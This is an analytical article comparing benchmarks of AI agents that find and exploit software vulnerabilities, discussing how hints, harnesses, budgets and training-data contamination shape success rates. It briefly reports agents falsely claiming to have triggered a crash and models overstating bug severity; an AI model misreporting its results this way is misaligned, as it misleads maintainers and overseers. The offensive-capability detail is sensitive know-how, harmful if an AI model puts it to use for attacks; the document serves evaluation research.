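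It is unclear whether the one real bug among the 30 findings survived the check. clearbluejar describes the five remaining findings as code that an attacker can reach but where something limits the damage, and says a person still has to check them. If that description fits all five, the check removed the only real bug along with 24 false ones, and the share of real findings fell from one in 30 to zero in five, even though the list looks much better. Losing that bug might be acceptable to someone looking only for vulnerabilities, since a kernel that gets stuck isn't always a security problem.

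clearbluejar also designed the check after reading the false reports that it was meant to remove. Running it on the second model's findings is a partial safeguard, but those came from the same 50 files. A fairer test would use a different directory with a different known bug.

Each step has worked separately. Gemma nearly always finds the bug when given the right file, and the reachability check keeps it. But neither Fort nor clearbluejar reports a run that started from a whole directory and ended with CVE-2026-4747 on a short list. Such a run would be cheap, since clearbluejar spent only about $12 on the entire project. Several runs on the unpatched kernel would show how often the bug ranks in the top 40, where Fort's review stopped.

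### Bugs that no tested model found

Filters and repeated runs can only help with bugs that the model reports at least some of the time. Fort also tried nano-analyzer on the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had found in 2025, and it reliably detected only a handful. The OpenSSL bug in the table above was detected most reliably, but in only 11 of 18 runs. Some of the others were not detected by any model. Fort expects this approach to miss many of AISLE's more complex logic bugs as well.

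It is hard to tell from this how many bugs the models can't find, because Fort doesn't say how many runs each model had on the bugs they all missed. A model that finds a bug in a third of its runs will miss it three times in a row about 30% of the time. But six models all missing the same bug is harder to attribute to chance, especially when one is GPT-5.4, which had a perfect record on everything in the table.

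AISLE's main system did find these bugs, so it must have had something that nano-analyzer lacks, perhaps a stronger model, the ability to run code, better targeting or more help from the company's experts. AISLE could test whether the model made the difference by running its main system with GPT-5.4-nano on the old OpenSSL code. If the small model then found the missing bugs, that would be the best evidence yet that the system matters more than the model. If it didn't, the "thousand adequate eyes" that Fort recommends would all miss the same bugs.

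## Benchmarks that vary what the model is told

Retests of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD bugs gave models very different amounts of help, but they also used different models, prompts and scoring rules, so it is hard to tell how much the help mattered. A benchmark can measure this more directly by keeping the bugs, the budget and the agent (a model in a harness that lets it act step by step) the same and adding information one piece at a time. The rise in the success rate after each addition measures how much that information helped that agent.

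### GPT-4 with and without the CVE description

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They collected 15 publicly known bugs in websites, container software and Python packages. GPT-4 ran in a 91-line harness with a terminal, a browser and web search, and had five tries at each bug. It exploited 13 of the 15 bugs (87%) when given the CVE description and one (7%) without it.

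With so few bugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98% with the description and from almost zero to 32% without it. These ranges don't overlap, so the description clearly helped, but the gap of 80 percentage points is only a rough estimate.

Fang and colleagues conclude that their agent was much better at exploiting bugs than at finding them, which is true but only partly explains its 7% success rate without the description. GPT-4 identified the right bug in five of the 15 cases without the description, but exploited only one of those five. If the description had only helped it identify the bug, it should have exploited about four. The agent also took slightly fewer actions on the harder task (21.3 on average, against 24.3), and they suspect this was partly because of the limit on how much text GPT-4 could handle at once. The 7% may therefore reflect a very simple harness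 as well as the missing description.

A follow-up, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), replaced the single agent with several. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the agents passed messages to share what they learned, and exploited bugs that were unpublished and previously unknown. That would be a much harder test than withholding the description of a known bug, although a bug that is new to an agent may already be known to others.

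The 7% figure is out of date, since Big Sleep and Mythos Preview have found real bugs without being given a description of them. Later benchmarks repeat the comparison with newer models and many more bugs.

### CyberGym's four levels

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these benchmarks, with 1,507 bugs from 188 projects. Nearly all are memory errors that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found in C and C++ programs. The agent gets the code from before the fix and a running copy of the program, and must produce a proof of concept. A crash oracle checks that the proof of concept crashes the unfixed version but not the fixed one.

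Wang and colleagues define four levels of help, and tested GPT-4.1 at all of them with OpenHands, a general-purpose harness.

| Level | What the agent gets | GPT-4.1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unfixed code | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a description of the bug | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also the crash trace, which lists the functions, files and line numbers that led to the crash | Well above Level 1 |
| 3 | Also the patch and the fixed code | Well above Level 1 |

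Level 1 is the main task, and its bug descriptions are strong hints. GPT-4.1 wrote each description by rephrasing the message developers had attached to their fix, and Wang and colleagues removed bugs whose message gave too little information. A typical description has 24 words and usually gives the bug's approximate location and cause. One example names the faulty function and the condition that triggers the bug. The median codebase has 387,491 lines, so a description can eliminate most of the search.

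Even so, GPT-4.1 failed on more than 90% of the tasks when given the description. In CyberGym, a model that has the description must still build an input that reaches the faulty code. When the original proof of concept was longer than 100 bytes, as it was for about two thirds of the bugs, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only about 10% of the time. Level 1 therefore measures the ability to construct inputs at least as much as the ability to understand bugs.

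Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest of the eleven models in the main Level 1 test, with 17.9%. Wang and colleagues had turned extended reasoning off or down for nearly all of them. On a random subset of 300 tasks, more reasoning raised GPT-5's rate from 7.7% to 22.0%, a larger increase than GPT-4.1 got from the description.

Scores have since risen sharply. Anthropic's figures, collected in a page of notes titled *CyberGym*, are 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview, with one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. The models were given a description of the weakness, so these are Level 1 scores. In June 2026 LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1, a model from Zhipu AI that anyone can download. Those are presumably Level 1 scores too, because CyberGym's own leaderboard ranks models at that level. All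 seven scores on LLM Stats came from developers, and nobody had independently verified them.

None of these recent scores is for Level 0, so we can't tell from them how often the models would have found the same bugs from the code alone. A company that has already run Level 1 could afford to run the same tasks again without the descriptions. Wang and colleagues put the cost of a full run at about $3,000 with reasoning off, though it would probably cost more with today's strongest models.

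*Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, argues that a difference between scores of 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark. It says some apparent failures came from mismatches between a bug's description, its patch and the expected crash.

### A category, a title, a full report

*BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), increases the hint in smaller steps. It contains 40 bugs in 25 real systems, and companies or open-source programmes had paid rewards for all of them. The agent first gets no hint. It then gets the bug's category in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software weakness, then also the title of the original report, and finally the whole report. Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task. The "custom" agents in the table use the same simple harness, while Claude Code and Codex CLI are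 commercial programming agents.

| Agent | Bugs found, no hint | Rewards, no hint | Rewards, category given | Bugs exploited, full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.0% | $1,350 | $2,700 | 57.5% |
| Codex CLI, o3 | 12.5% | $3,720 | $6,630 | 47.5% |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | $2,400 | $1,475 | 32.5% |
| Custom, o3 | 0% | $0 | $1,350 | 37.5% |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0% | $0 | $2,400 | 55.0% |
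| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | $1,080 | $125 | 40.0% |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | $1,025 | $3,575 | 67.5% |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | $125 | $450 | 37.5% |

The average success rate rises from 4% with no hint to 47% with the full report. Some of this increase comes from changes in the task rather than from information about the bug. With the full report, the agent also gets a program that checks for one particular attack, and any details needed to carry it out, such as the identifier of the project it must delete. Without a hint, the agent has to decide what counts as a successful attack.

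When agents are told the category, the total reward rises by about half, from $5,825 to $8,830, counting each bug once. Adding up every agent's rewards gives a larger rise, from $9,700 to $18,705, but counts a bug again for each agent that found it. Two agents earned less with the category. A correct category is unlikely to make an agent worse, so these drops are probably due to chance, which can affect the results a lot when there are only 40 tasks and one large reward can dominate a total.

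Zhang and colleagues suggest that a harness could supply the category without any human help, by trying each of the fewer than 1,000 categories in turn. This would turn a hint into general expertise. However, the cost depends on the length of the list. Codex CLI with o3 cost an estimated $98 for all 40 tasks when it got the right category each time, and earned $6,630. Trying 1,000 categories on every task would cost about $98,000. Trying only the 27 categories that occur in the benchmark would cost about $2,600, which is less than the rewards, but somebody would have to know in advance which 27 to try. (The extra runs might also find other bugs, and would certainly produce more reports to check.)

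The ranking of the agents also changes with the amount of help. GPT-4.1 found nothing without a hint but beat both Codex CLI agents with the full report. Codex CLI with o3 found the most bugs without a hint, but three agents beat it with the full report. Some of this is probably luck, since the lead Codex CLI with o3 had without a hint was only five bugs to two. Even so, the best model at Level 1 of CyberGym may not be the best at unguided discovery.

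### Public information about web bugs

For *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 100 known web bugs, all with CVE entries, and asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to write a proof of concept for each. To separate the kinds of information that become public after a bug's disclosure, they started with the description, then added the patch, then the full text of the files that the patch changes. Next they added other relevant functions, which they had picked out by hand, and finally a better prompt with worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and feedback on failed attempts.

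| What the model gets | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 8% | 8% |
| Also the patch | 13% | 20% |
| Also the changed files | 21% | 34% |
| Also other relevant functions | 38% | 54% |
| Also the better prompt and feedback | 68% | 72% |

The two models perform equally well with only a description. As Zhao and colleagues add code, DeepSeek-R1 leads by 7, then 13, then 16 points, presumably because it makes better use of the code. The better prompt then cuts its lead to 4 points. The gap between the models therefore depends on what they are given, and the last change is consistent with the negative interaction described earlier, in which a richer harness helps the weaker model more.

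The information in the fourth row would be hard to classify in a real search. Here it is a hint, because people who knew each bug traced how an attacker's input reaches the faulty code and selected the functions along the way. The hint was very valuable. Zhao and colleagues found that more than 80% of each model's earlier failures involved missing information about how to get from a public page to the faulty code. But an agent that could open files and search the code might have found the selected functions itself. The same information can therefore come from a person in one test and from the harness in another, and a model tested without tools will seem to need more hints than it would in practice.

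Much of the gap between the 8% success rate with a description and Fang and colleagues' 87% may come from the scoring. In the tests with public information alone, Zhao and colleagues counted a success only when all three of a model's attempts worked. Fang and colleagues counted a success if any of five attempts worked, and GPT-4 succeeded in 40% of its individual attempts. If every attempt on every bug had an independent 40% chance of success, requiring all three to work would give 6%, and requiring any of five to work would give 92%. The scoring doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two studies also used different bugs and GPT-4 had tools. But even benchmarks with the same hint can't be compared until we know how each one counts repeated attempts.

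### Bugs the model may remember

Withholding the bug's description doesn't rule out contamination. Once developers fix a bug in open-source software, the patch, its commit message, the CVE entry and any articles about the bug can end up in training data. The model may also have seen the fixed code without reading about the bug. It could then spot a missing check from memory, which would look just like careful analysis.

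CyberGym's descriptions may make this problem worse. GPT-4.1 wrote them, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone of the developers' message as far as possible. A model that saw the original message in training therefore gets a cue very close to it.

The usual test is to split the bugs by the model's training cutoff. Wang and colleagues did this at Level 1 for four models.

| Model | Bugs disclosed before the cut-off | Bugs disclosed after it |
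|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

Three of the four models did slightly better on the later bugs, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has a limited effect. This is reasonable for three of the models, but the evidence on GPT-4.1 is too limited to support it. GPT-4.1 succeeded in eight of 142 tasks on later bugs, so its true success rate on them could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. Memory might therefore account for most of its success on the earlier bugs or for none of it.

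At Level 0, without a description, GPT-4.1 reproduced five of the same 142 later bugs, or 3.5%, which matches its rate on the whole benchmark. Adding the description raised its successes from five to eight on the later bugs, but from about 48 to 133 on the earlier ones. Descriptions may help partly by helping the model recall something in its training data. The difference could also be due to chance, since a few more successes on the later bugs would remove it. Repeating the comparison with a stronger model, which would succeed more often, could show which explanation is right.

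Fang and colleagues also compared the bugs' publication dates with GPT-4's training cut-off. With the description, GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 bugs published after the cut-off and all four of the earlier ones. But the agent could search the web, so it could have read about bugs that weren't in its training data. The cut-off is also an imprecise dividing line. One of the 11 bugs has a CVE number from 2023 and a publication date in March 2024, four months after the cut-off, so people may well have discussed or fixed it publicly before the cut-off. BountyBench's results are less exposed to this problem, because bugs disclosed after the relevant model's cut-off account for $7,920 of the $9,700 that the agents earned without a hint.

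A date split also stops working as models get newer. CyberGym's most recent bug dates from April 2025, so if a model's training data runs past that date, the benchmark has no later bugs to compare with the earlier ones. Vals AI, which publishes evaluations of AI models, addresses this in its own CyberBench by using vulnerabilities from after CyberGym's period, but it will have to keep collecting new ones.

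Researchers can also rename functions and rearrange files without removing the bug, and see whether the model does worse. If it does, it may have been relying on memory, but the altered code may also be harder to read. A fair test would make the same changes to code containing bugs that the model can't have seen, and compare the two drops in performance.

Unpublished bugs are the best protection against a model's prior knowledge, and Galea Curmi and Wilde based their experiment on them. *ZeroDayBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Lau, Sloot and colleagues cited in *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), is also meant to test agents on "unseen zero-day vulnerabilities", according to its title.

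### Bugs that do not count

CyberGym also uncovered unpublished bugs by accident. Wang and colleagues found 759 proofs of concept that crashed the *fixed* version of a program, which the benchmark scores as failures. When they checked these by hand, they found nine previously unknown bugs and 18 incomplete fixes for the original bugs. The new bugs had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days.

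This scoring matters most at Level 0, where the agent has no description and could reasonably report any bug. Agents had instructions to stop once they triggered a crash, so an agent that found a different real bug first would get no credit. The 3.5% therefore understates how often GPT-4.1 found any real bug. Similarly, BountyBench counts an attack that uses a bug outside its list only if the attack does obvious damage, such as taking down the server or deleting data.

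Wang and colleagues then ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 without a target on the latest code of 431 projects, with 1,748 programs to attack, and checked the crashes by hand. GPT-4.1 found seven new bugs, and GPT-5, with high reasoning, found 22, or about one for every 79 programs. Both models found four of the same bugs, so they found 25 between them. GPT-5 missed three that GPT-4.1 found, so even the weaker model was worth running. The total for the whole study was 34.

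GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4.1 at Level 1, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that CyberGym is a reliable guide to real-world ability. The match is encouraging, but two models would come out in the same order on both tests half the time by chance. Running the open search with eight or ten models would be a much better test of whether success with a description predicts success without one.

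In the benchmark itself, the agent is also told that there is a bug to find. Even at Level 0, CyberGym's instructions refer to "a software vulnerability" and tell the agent to trigger it. None of the 1,507 tasks uses sound code, where the right answer would be to report nothing. In a real search, most of the code is sound, so the false-alarm rate can matter more than the detection rate, as the calculations for rare bugs showed.

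All of CyberGym's targets are also bugs that a fuzzer had already found. A model is most useful for bugs that fuzzers miss, and CyberGym's success rates may not apply to those.

An agent can submit one proof of concept after another to the crash oracle until something crashes, with no penalty for wrong answers. About 30% of GPT-4.1's runs at Level 0 ended early because the agent gave up or wrongly claimed to have succeeded. CyberGym scores both as failures, but outside a benchmark, only the false claim would waste a maintainer's time.

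## Benchmarks that swap models and harnesses

Running several models in one harness gives a model spread, the gap between the best and worst scores. The harness spread is the same gap when one model runs in several harnesses. If the model spread is larger, changing the model affected scores on that benchmark more than changing the harness did, at least among the models and harnesses tested.

The cleanest design runs every combination of model and harness several times. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses this design on medical tasks, so it can separate the variation in scores due to the model, the harness, their interaction, and chance differences between repeated runs. The security studies below omit many combinations, so they support only some of these comparisons.

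### Finding a bug and patching it

*CyberGym-E2E* has 920 memory bugs from 139 open-source projects. In the full task, the agent gets the old code and its build tools, but no description of the bug, and has to write a proof of concept and a patch. Shi and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the proof of concept crashes the program, the patch stops that crash, and the project's own tests still pass. In the patch-only task, the agent gets the original proof of concept and the crash log, and only has to fix the bug.

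The main test used 615 of the bugs, with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes for each.

| Model | Harness | Patch only | Full task: crash | Full task: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.4% | 18.1% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenHands | 68.9% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% |
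| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% |

Opus 4.5 fixed 82% of the bugs when given the proof of concept, but completed only 19% of the full tasks. Shi and colleagues conclude that the hard part is finding a bug, not patching it. The gap has since narrowed, with GPT-5.4 in Codex scoring 87.1% on patching and 65.9% on the full task across all 920 bugs.

The full task also gives credit for any bug the agent finds. Only 22.2% of GPT-5.4's runs produced a patch that also fixed the intended bug, so about two thirds of its successes involved a different one. This makes the task closer to unguided discovery than CyberGym's version without a description, which gives credit only for the chosen bug. However, the agent still learns from the prompt that there is a vulnerability, which types of memory bug to look for, and how to trace input through the code.

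Only two comparisons in the table change the model or the harness alone. In Claude Code, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 adds 6.8 points for producing a crash and 8.6 for the full task. With Sonnet 4.5, switching from OpenHands to Claude Code adds 8.8 and 5.2 points, respectively. The model and the harness therefore made a similar difference. The GPT and Gemini rows don't separate the two effects, because each changes both the model and the harness.

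Shi and colleagues attribute OpenHands' lower scores to its reading whole files. Claude Code searches for text, reads only the relevant parts and keeps a list of tasks, so it gets more done for the same money. Some of the difference in scores between harnesses may therefore come from the budget.

### How the cost limit changed the ranking

Opus 4.5 costs more per token than the other models, and more than half of its runs stopped at the $10 limit. The table shows success on the full task at different cost limits per bug.

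| Model | $1 | $2 | $5 | $10 | No cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 20.7% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 22.6% | Not tested |

Opus 4.5 ranks last with cost limits of $1 and $2, third at $5 and $10, and first with no limit. The first-place ranking is unfair because the other models kept their limits, and GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were still improving between $5 and $10. Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped improving by $5, so it is the safest model to compare with Opus 4.5 without a limit. Removing the limit on Opus 4.5 widens the spread between models in Claude Code from 8.6 points to 23.5.

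The ranking changes again under time limits, where Opus 4.5 with no cost limit leads after 30, 60 and 90 minutes. It gained 9.3 points in the second half-hour and 10.9 in the third, so it might have kept improving with more time, although Shi and colleagues say that extra time brings diminishing returns.

The newer models show the same effect. Opus 4.6 scored 37.9% with the $10 limit, 28 points behind GPT-5.4, and 62.6% without it, three points behind. The capped score is useful to a company with $10 to spend on each bug, but it would badly mislead anyone estimating what a well-funded attacker could do.

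Shi and colleagues also gave the models a second attempt at tasks they had failed, with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of what went wrong. This addition to the harness raised Opus 4.5's score from 34.1% to 41.2% and Sonnet 4.5's from 10.6% to 15.4%. They credit the explanation for the gains because, without it, the models mostly failed the same tasks again, but they don't report a score for plain second attempts.

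### Predicting an input

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from a different team, isolates one skill that an agent needs to write a proof of concept. A program's code branches wherever it tests a condition. The team ran a fuzzer on 16 real programs, recorded 60 branches that were hard to reach, and hid the inputs that had reached them. An agent gets the source code and has to write an input that makes the program take a given branch. Triggering a real bug requires the same reasoning about which input will lead the program to a particular place, but here the agent doesn't have to recognise faulty code, because the branch isn't a bug.

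In one version of the test, the agent gets no feedback. In the other, the harness lets it submit inputs and returns a score for how close the program came to the branch.

The study covers only 15 of the 35 possible combinations of its seven models and five harnesses. Most of the 15 use Claude Code or Terminus 2, a general-purpose harness.

| Model | Claude Code, no feedback | Claude Code, feedback | Terminus 2, no feedback | Terminus 2, feedback |
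|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 55.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% | 6.9% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% | 2.0% | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 25.0% | 35.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

In Claude Code, feedback raises the average from 19.3% to 36.4% and narrows the spread between models from 48 points to 32. The interaction between feedback and model strength is negative, since feedback adds only five points for Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model, but 27 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6.

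Five of the models ran in both harnesses. With feedback, the harness matters more than the model. Claude Code beats Terminus 2 by an average of 26 points, while scores vary across models by 18 points in Claude Code and 21 in Terminus 2. Without feedback, the average gap between harnesses falls to 9 points. Scores then vary across models by 25 points in Claude Code and 5 in Terminus 2, so the model matters more than the harness only in Claude Code.

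Two models also ran, with feedback, in their own developers' harnesses. Kimi-K2.6 scored 16.7% in Kimi Code, and Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% in Qwen Coder. Both did better there than in Terminus 2 but much worse than in Claude Code. Doing more work doesn't explain the differences. Kimi-K2.6 made a median of 242.5 tool calls in Terminus 2, where it succeeded less often, and 68 in Kimi Code.

The model's reasoning setting also had a large effect. In Claude Code with feedback, GLM-5.1 scored 25.0% at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. At high effort, it beat four of the other models at their default settings. Without feedback, its scores were 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%.

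GLM-5.1's default setting did worse than all three of these settings, both with and without feedback. If the default is the same as one of them, that difference is due to chance. Each combination had only one trial per task, so chance could easily affect the results. If all seven models had a true success rate of 35%, the best and worst could typically differ by up to about 17 points on 60 tasks by chance alone.

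Some samples are even smaller. *SWE-Test* excludes trials that returned no score. It reports one success for Kimi-K2.6 in Terminus 2 with feedback, a rate of 3.7%, so only 27 of the 60 trials can have returned a score. If the harness caused the missing scores, excluding those trials makes Terminus 2 look better than it was. The 31-point gap to Claude Code is still too large for the small sample to explain.

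The team also tested five of the models on finding real bugs. Each had 12 hours on each of 11 programs, starting from the inputs that a fuzzer had collected in 72 hours. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview found seven confirmed bugs, GLM-5.2 five, Kimi-K2.6 four, DeepSeek-V4-Pro two and Qwen3.7-Max none. Together they found 13 different bugs. The models ranked in the same order on their scores in Claude Code with feedback, except that Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro tied there. A random order would match about one time in 60, so scores on predicting inputs seem to be a reasonable guide to finding bugs. But the counts are small, the leading model was a preview version, and some of the bugs may not be vulnerabilities.

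### Program analysis around a cheaper model

A harness can also give the model the results of conventional program analysis. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation*, Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues (2026) built such a harness, PAGENT, around two DeepSeek models. The task is to reproduce a known bug, given its location in the code.

Before the model starts, analysis software finds which functions outside input can reach and applies rules for 12 types of bug. For the given location, it reports the type of bug, the faulty function, the chain of calls leading to it, and the condition the input must break. The model then writes an input, and PAGENT runs it. If the program doesn't crash, PAGENT reports which parts of the code ran. In one example, this report showed that the input had selected the wrong type of processor, so the program never reached the faulty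 code. The model corrected the input and triggered the bug.

On 203 bugs from CyberGym, PAGENT succeeded on 130 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 86 with DeepSeek-V3.1. The best comparison agent, which used GPT-5, succeeded on 56. Just over half of the bugs came from binutils, a collection of programming tools, where PAGENT with DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on 64 and the comparison agent on 19. On the other nine projects, they succeeded on 66 and 37. PAGENT with DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore succeeded on 2.3 times as many bugs as the comparison agent overall, but 1.8 times as many outside binutils.

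The comparison agents had more information about each bug. They got a written description and the full crash trace, while PAGENT got only the location. But Desai and colleagues do not say whether they gave the agents equal budgets. They stress that DeepSeek's output tokens cost about a thirty-third as much as those of its rivals, but a run may go through many attempts, so the token price is a poor guide to the cost of a run. PAGENT's prompt also told the model not to give up until it triggered a crash. That instruction alone could have helped, since agents in CyberGym often stopped early.

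The scoring may differ too. Desai and colleagues report that 32 of PAGENT's proofs of concept also crash the fixed program, and CyberGym's rule would count such proofs as failures. Even if all 32 are among PAGENT's 130 successes, removing them would leave 98, still well above GPT-5's 56.

Desai and colleagues then removed parts of PAGENT. The approximate figures below follow from the percentage changes that they report.

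| Successes out of 203 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No program analysis | About 28 | About 48 |
| Analysis of the source code only | About 65 | About 75 |
| Also feedback from running the program | 86 | 130 |

Here the harness matters much more than the model. The complete analysis adds about 58 successes for the older model and 82 for the newer one, while switching to the newer model adds about 20 without the analysis and 44 with it. The interaction is about +24, so unlike the feedback in *SWE-Test*, this harness helped the better model more.

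Part of that gain may come from telling the model where the bug is. In PAGENT, the model seems to receive the bug's location only as part of the source-code analysis. If so, removing the analysis also removed the location, and the table combines the benefits of the software and of knowing the location. Giving the model the location without the analysis would separate the two.

The most useful test missing from the study is GPT-5 running inside PAGENT. The study shows that a cheaper model in a rich harness can beat a stronger model in a simpler one, but not how much the stronger model would gain from the rich harness.

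### Why the spreads disagree

The table brings together the comparisons in which only the model or only the harness changed. All figures are in percentage points.

| Test | Model spread | Harness spread |
|---|---|---|
| *CyberGym-E2E*, $10 limit | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| *CyberGym-E2E*, no cost limit for Opus 4.5 | 23.5 | 5.2 |
| *SWE-Test*, feedback, five models | 18.4 to 20.7 | 14.3 to 31.7 |
| *SWE-Test*, no feedback, five models | 5.2 to 25.0 | 0 to 19.8 |
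| PAGENT, all or no program analysis | About 10 to 22 | About 29 to 40 |

These figures don't measure how much models and harnesses matter in general. Desai and colleagues compared two versions of the same model family with and without a lot of specialised help, so a large harness spread was likely. Adding a very weak model would have widened the model spread without any change to PAGENT. Lewontin raised the same objection to dividing variation between causes. The number of options also matters, because the gap between the best and worst of seven models will usually be larger than the gap between two harnesses, even if all the differences are luck.

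General tests of AI agents have the same problem. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that the spread in scores across models was 5.2 times the spread across harnesses. But their models ranged from the tiny GPT-5-nano to Opus 4.6, and each ran in only two harnesses. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, looked at public results for 20 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and found that the median model's score varied by 13.6 points across harnesses. Those results came from many teams with different settings and budgets, so the harness was not the only thing that changed.

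In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran every combination of ten models and seven harnesses once on 274 office and programming tasks. Average scores have a spread of 17.9 points across models and 7.2 across harnesses, so the model seems to matter more than twice as much. Without the two small, locally run models, the spreads are 4.9 and 4.3, and the model and harness matter about equally. If we also leave out Nanobot, the weakest harness, the spreads are 5.2 and 1.4, and the model seems to matter almost four times as much.

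## A controlled experiment on unpublished bugs

Most of the benchmarks above use published bugs and test only some combinations of model and harness. Galea Curmi and Wilde instead scanned a production codebase whose bugs were not public. They ran 24 models with one prompt, then gave four of the models eight combinations of prompt and background material. They ran every scan twice.

In their second experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde weighted each security bug by severity, from 5 points for critical to 2 for low. Switching from a minimal prompt to an engineered prompt with a call graph raised the total score by 86% for Gemma-4-31B, a small model that anyone can download; 36% for GLM-5.1, a mid-range model; 20% for Composer-2.5, a cheap but strong commercial model; and 2% for GPT-5.5, the frontier model of the four. They conclude that added context helps weaker models most, which would be a negative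 interaction between model and harness. But the comparison changes the prompt and the context together, and their other results make the conclusion less certain.

The codebase, codenamed Conduit, is a gateway that passes requests from applications to different companies' language models. Galea Curmi and Wilde withhold its real name because some of the bugs are still unpatched. The source code is public, but no account of these bugs had been published, so the models could not have seen one in training.

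### How DeepSec searches

DeepSec's text patterns picked out about 150 files in Conduit. An agent then investigated these in batches, rated the severity of each bug it reported, and rechecked its own reports. The prompts for investigating and rechecking forbid running the code, so the agent has no crash oracle at any stage.

DeepSec depends on an existing agent program to open and search files, and the program varied by model. The GPT models ran in Codex, the Claude models in Anthropic's agent software, Composer and Grok in Cursor, and one GLM model in OpenCode. The other 15 models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that gives the model a command line and little else. The first experiment therefore compares 24 pairs of model and agent program.

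Vercel's *Introducing deepsec* describes a harness built around Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that works best on applications and services. Conduit is a service, and the engineered prompt suits it well. The prompt's table of about 27 vulnerability types includes endpoints that let people run up bills on paid AI services, an obvious risk for an AI gateway. The prompt provides general expertise rather than a hint about a specific bug, but it might help less on an operating system.

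### From report to confirmed bug

Different models describe the same bug in different words, so Galea Curmi and Wilde grouped the reports by root cause. A model from a different family then reviewed the source code, and a new finding counted only if a proof of concept also worked on an isolated copy of the program. Two higher levels of confirmation were optional: a proof of concept that works on the faulty code but fails on the patched code, and acceptance by the maintainers or a CVE.

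They define the false-report rate as

(F + U + B) / (T + F + U + B),

where T is the number of confirmed findings, F the number rejected, U the number left unresolved, and B the number for which no proof of concept could be completed. A real bug that is hard to demonstrate therefore counts against the model. The rate covers only reports that the model kept after its own recheck, so it describes what a user would see.

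A working proof of concept is weaker evidence here than a crash in a C program. In the example that Galea Curmi and Wilde describe, it shows that the code lets a caller make the gateway contact an unintended address, but a particular installation may have other protections that block the attack. The engineered prompt tells models not to accept protections at the edge of the network as sufficient. Feedback from maintainers suggests that the models usually overstate severity. The weighted scores depend on the models' severity ratings, although reviewers corrected some of them.

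The first experiment produced 265 confirmed security causes and 511 ordinary defects, or about five per scanned file. The codebase's maintainers are unlikely to consider all of them worth fixing. However, the same procedure has found bugs in other projects that received CVEs, including one in Axios and one in python-multipart, so outsiders have accepted at least some of its findings.

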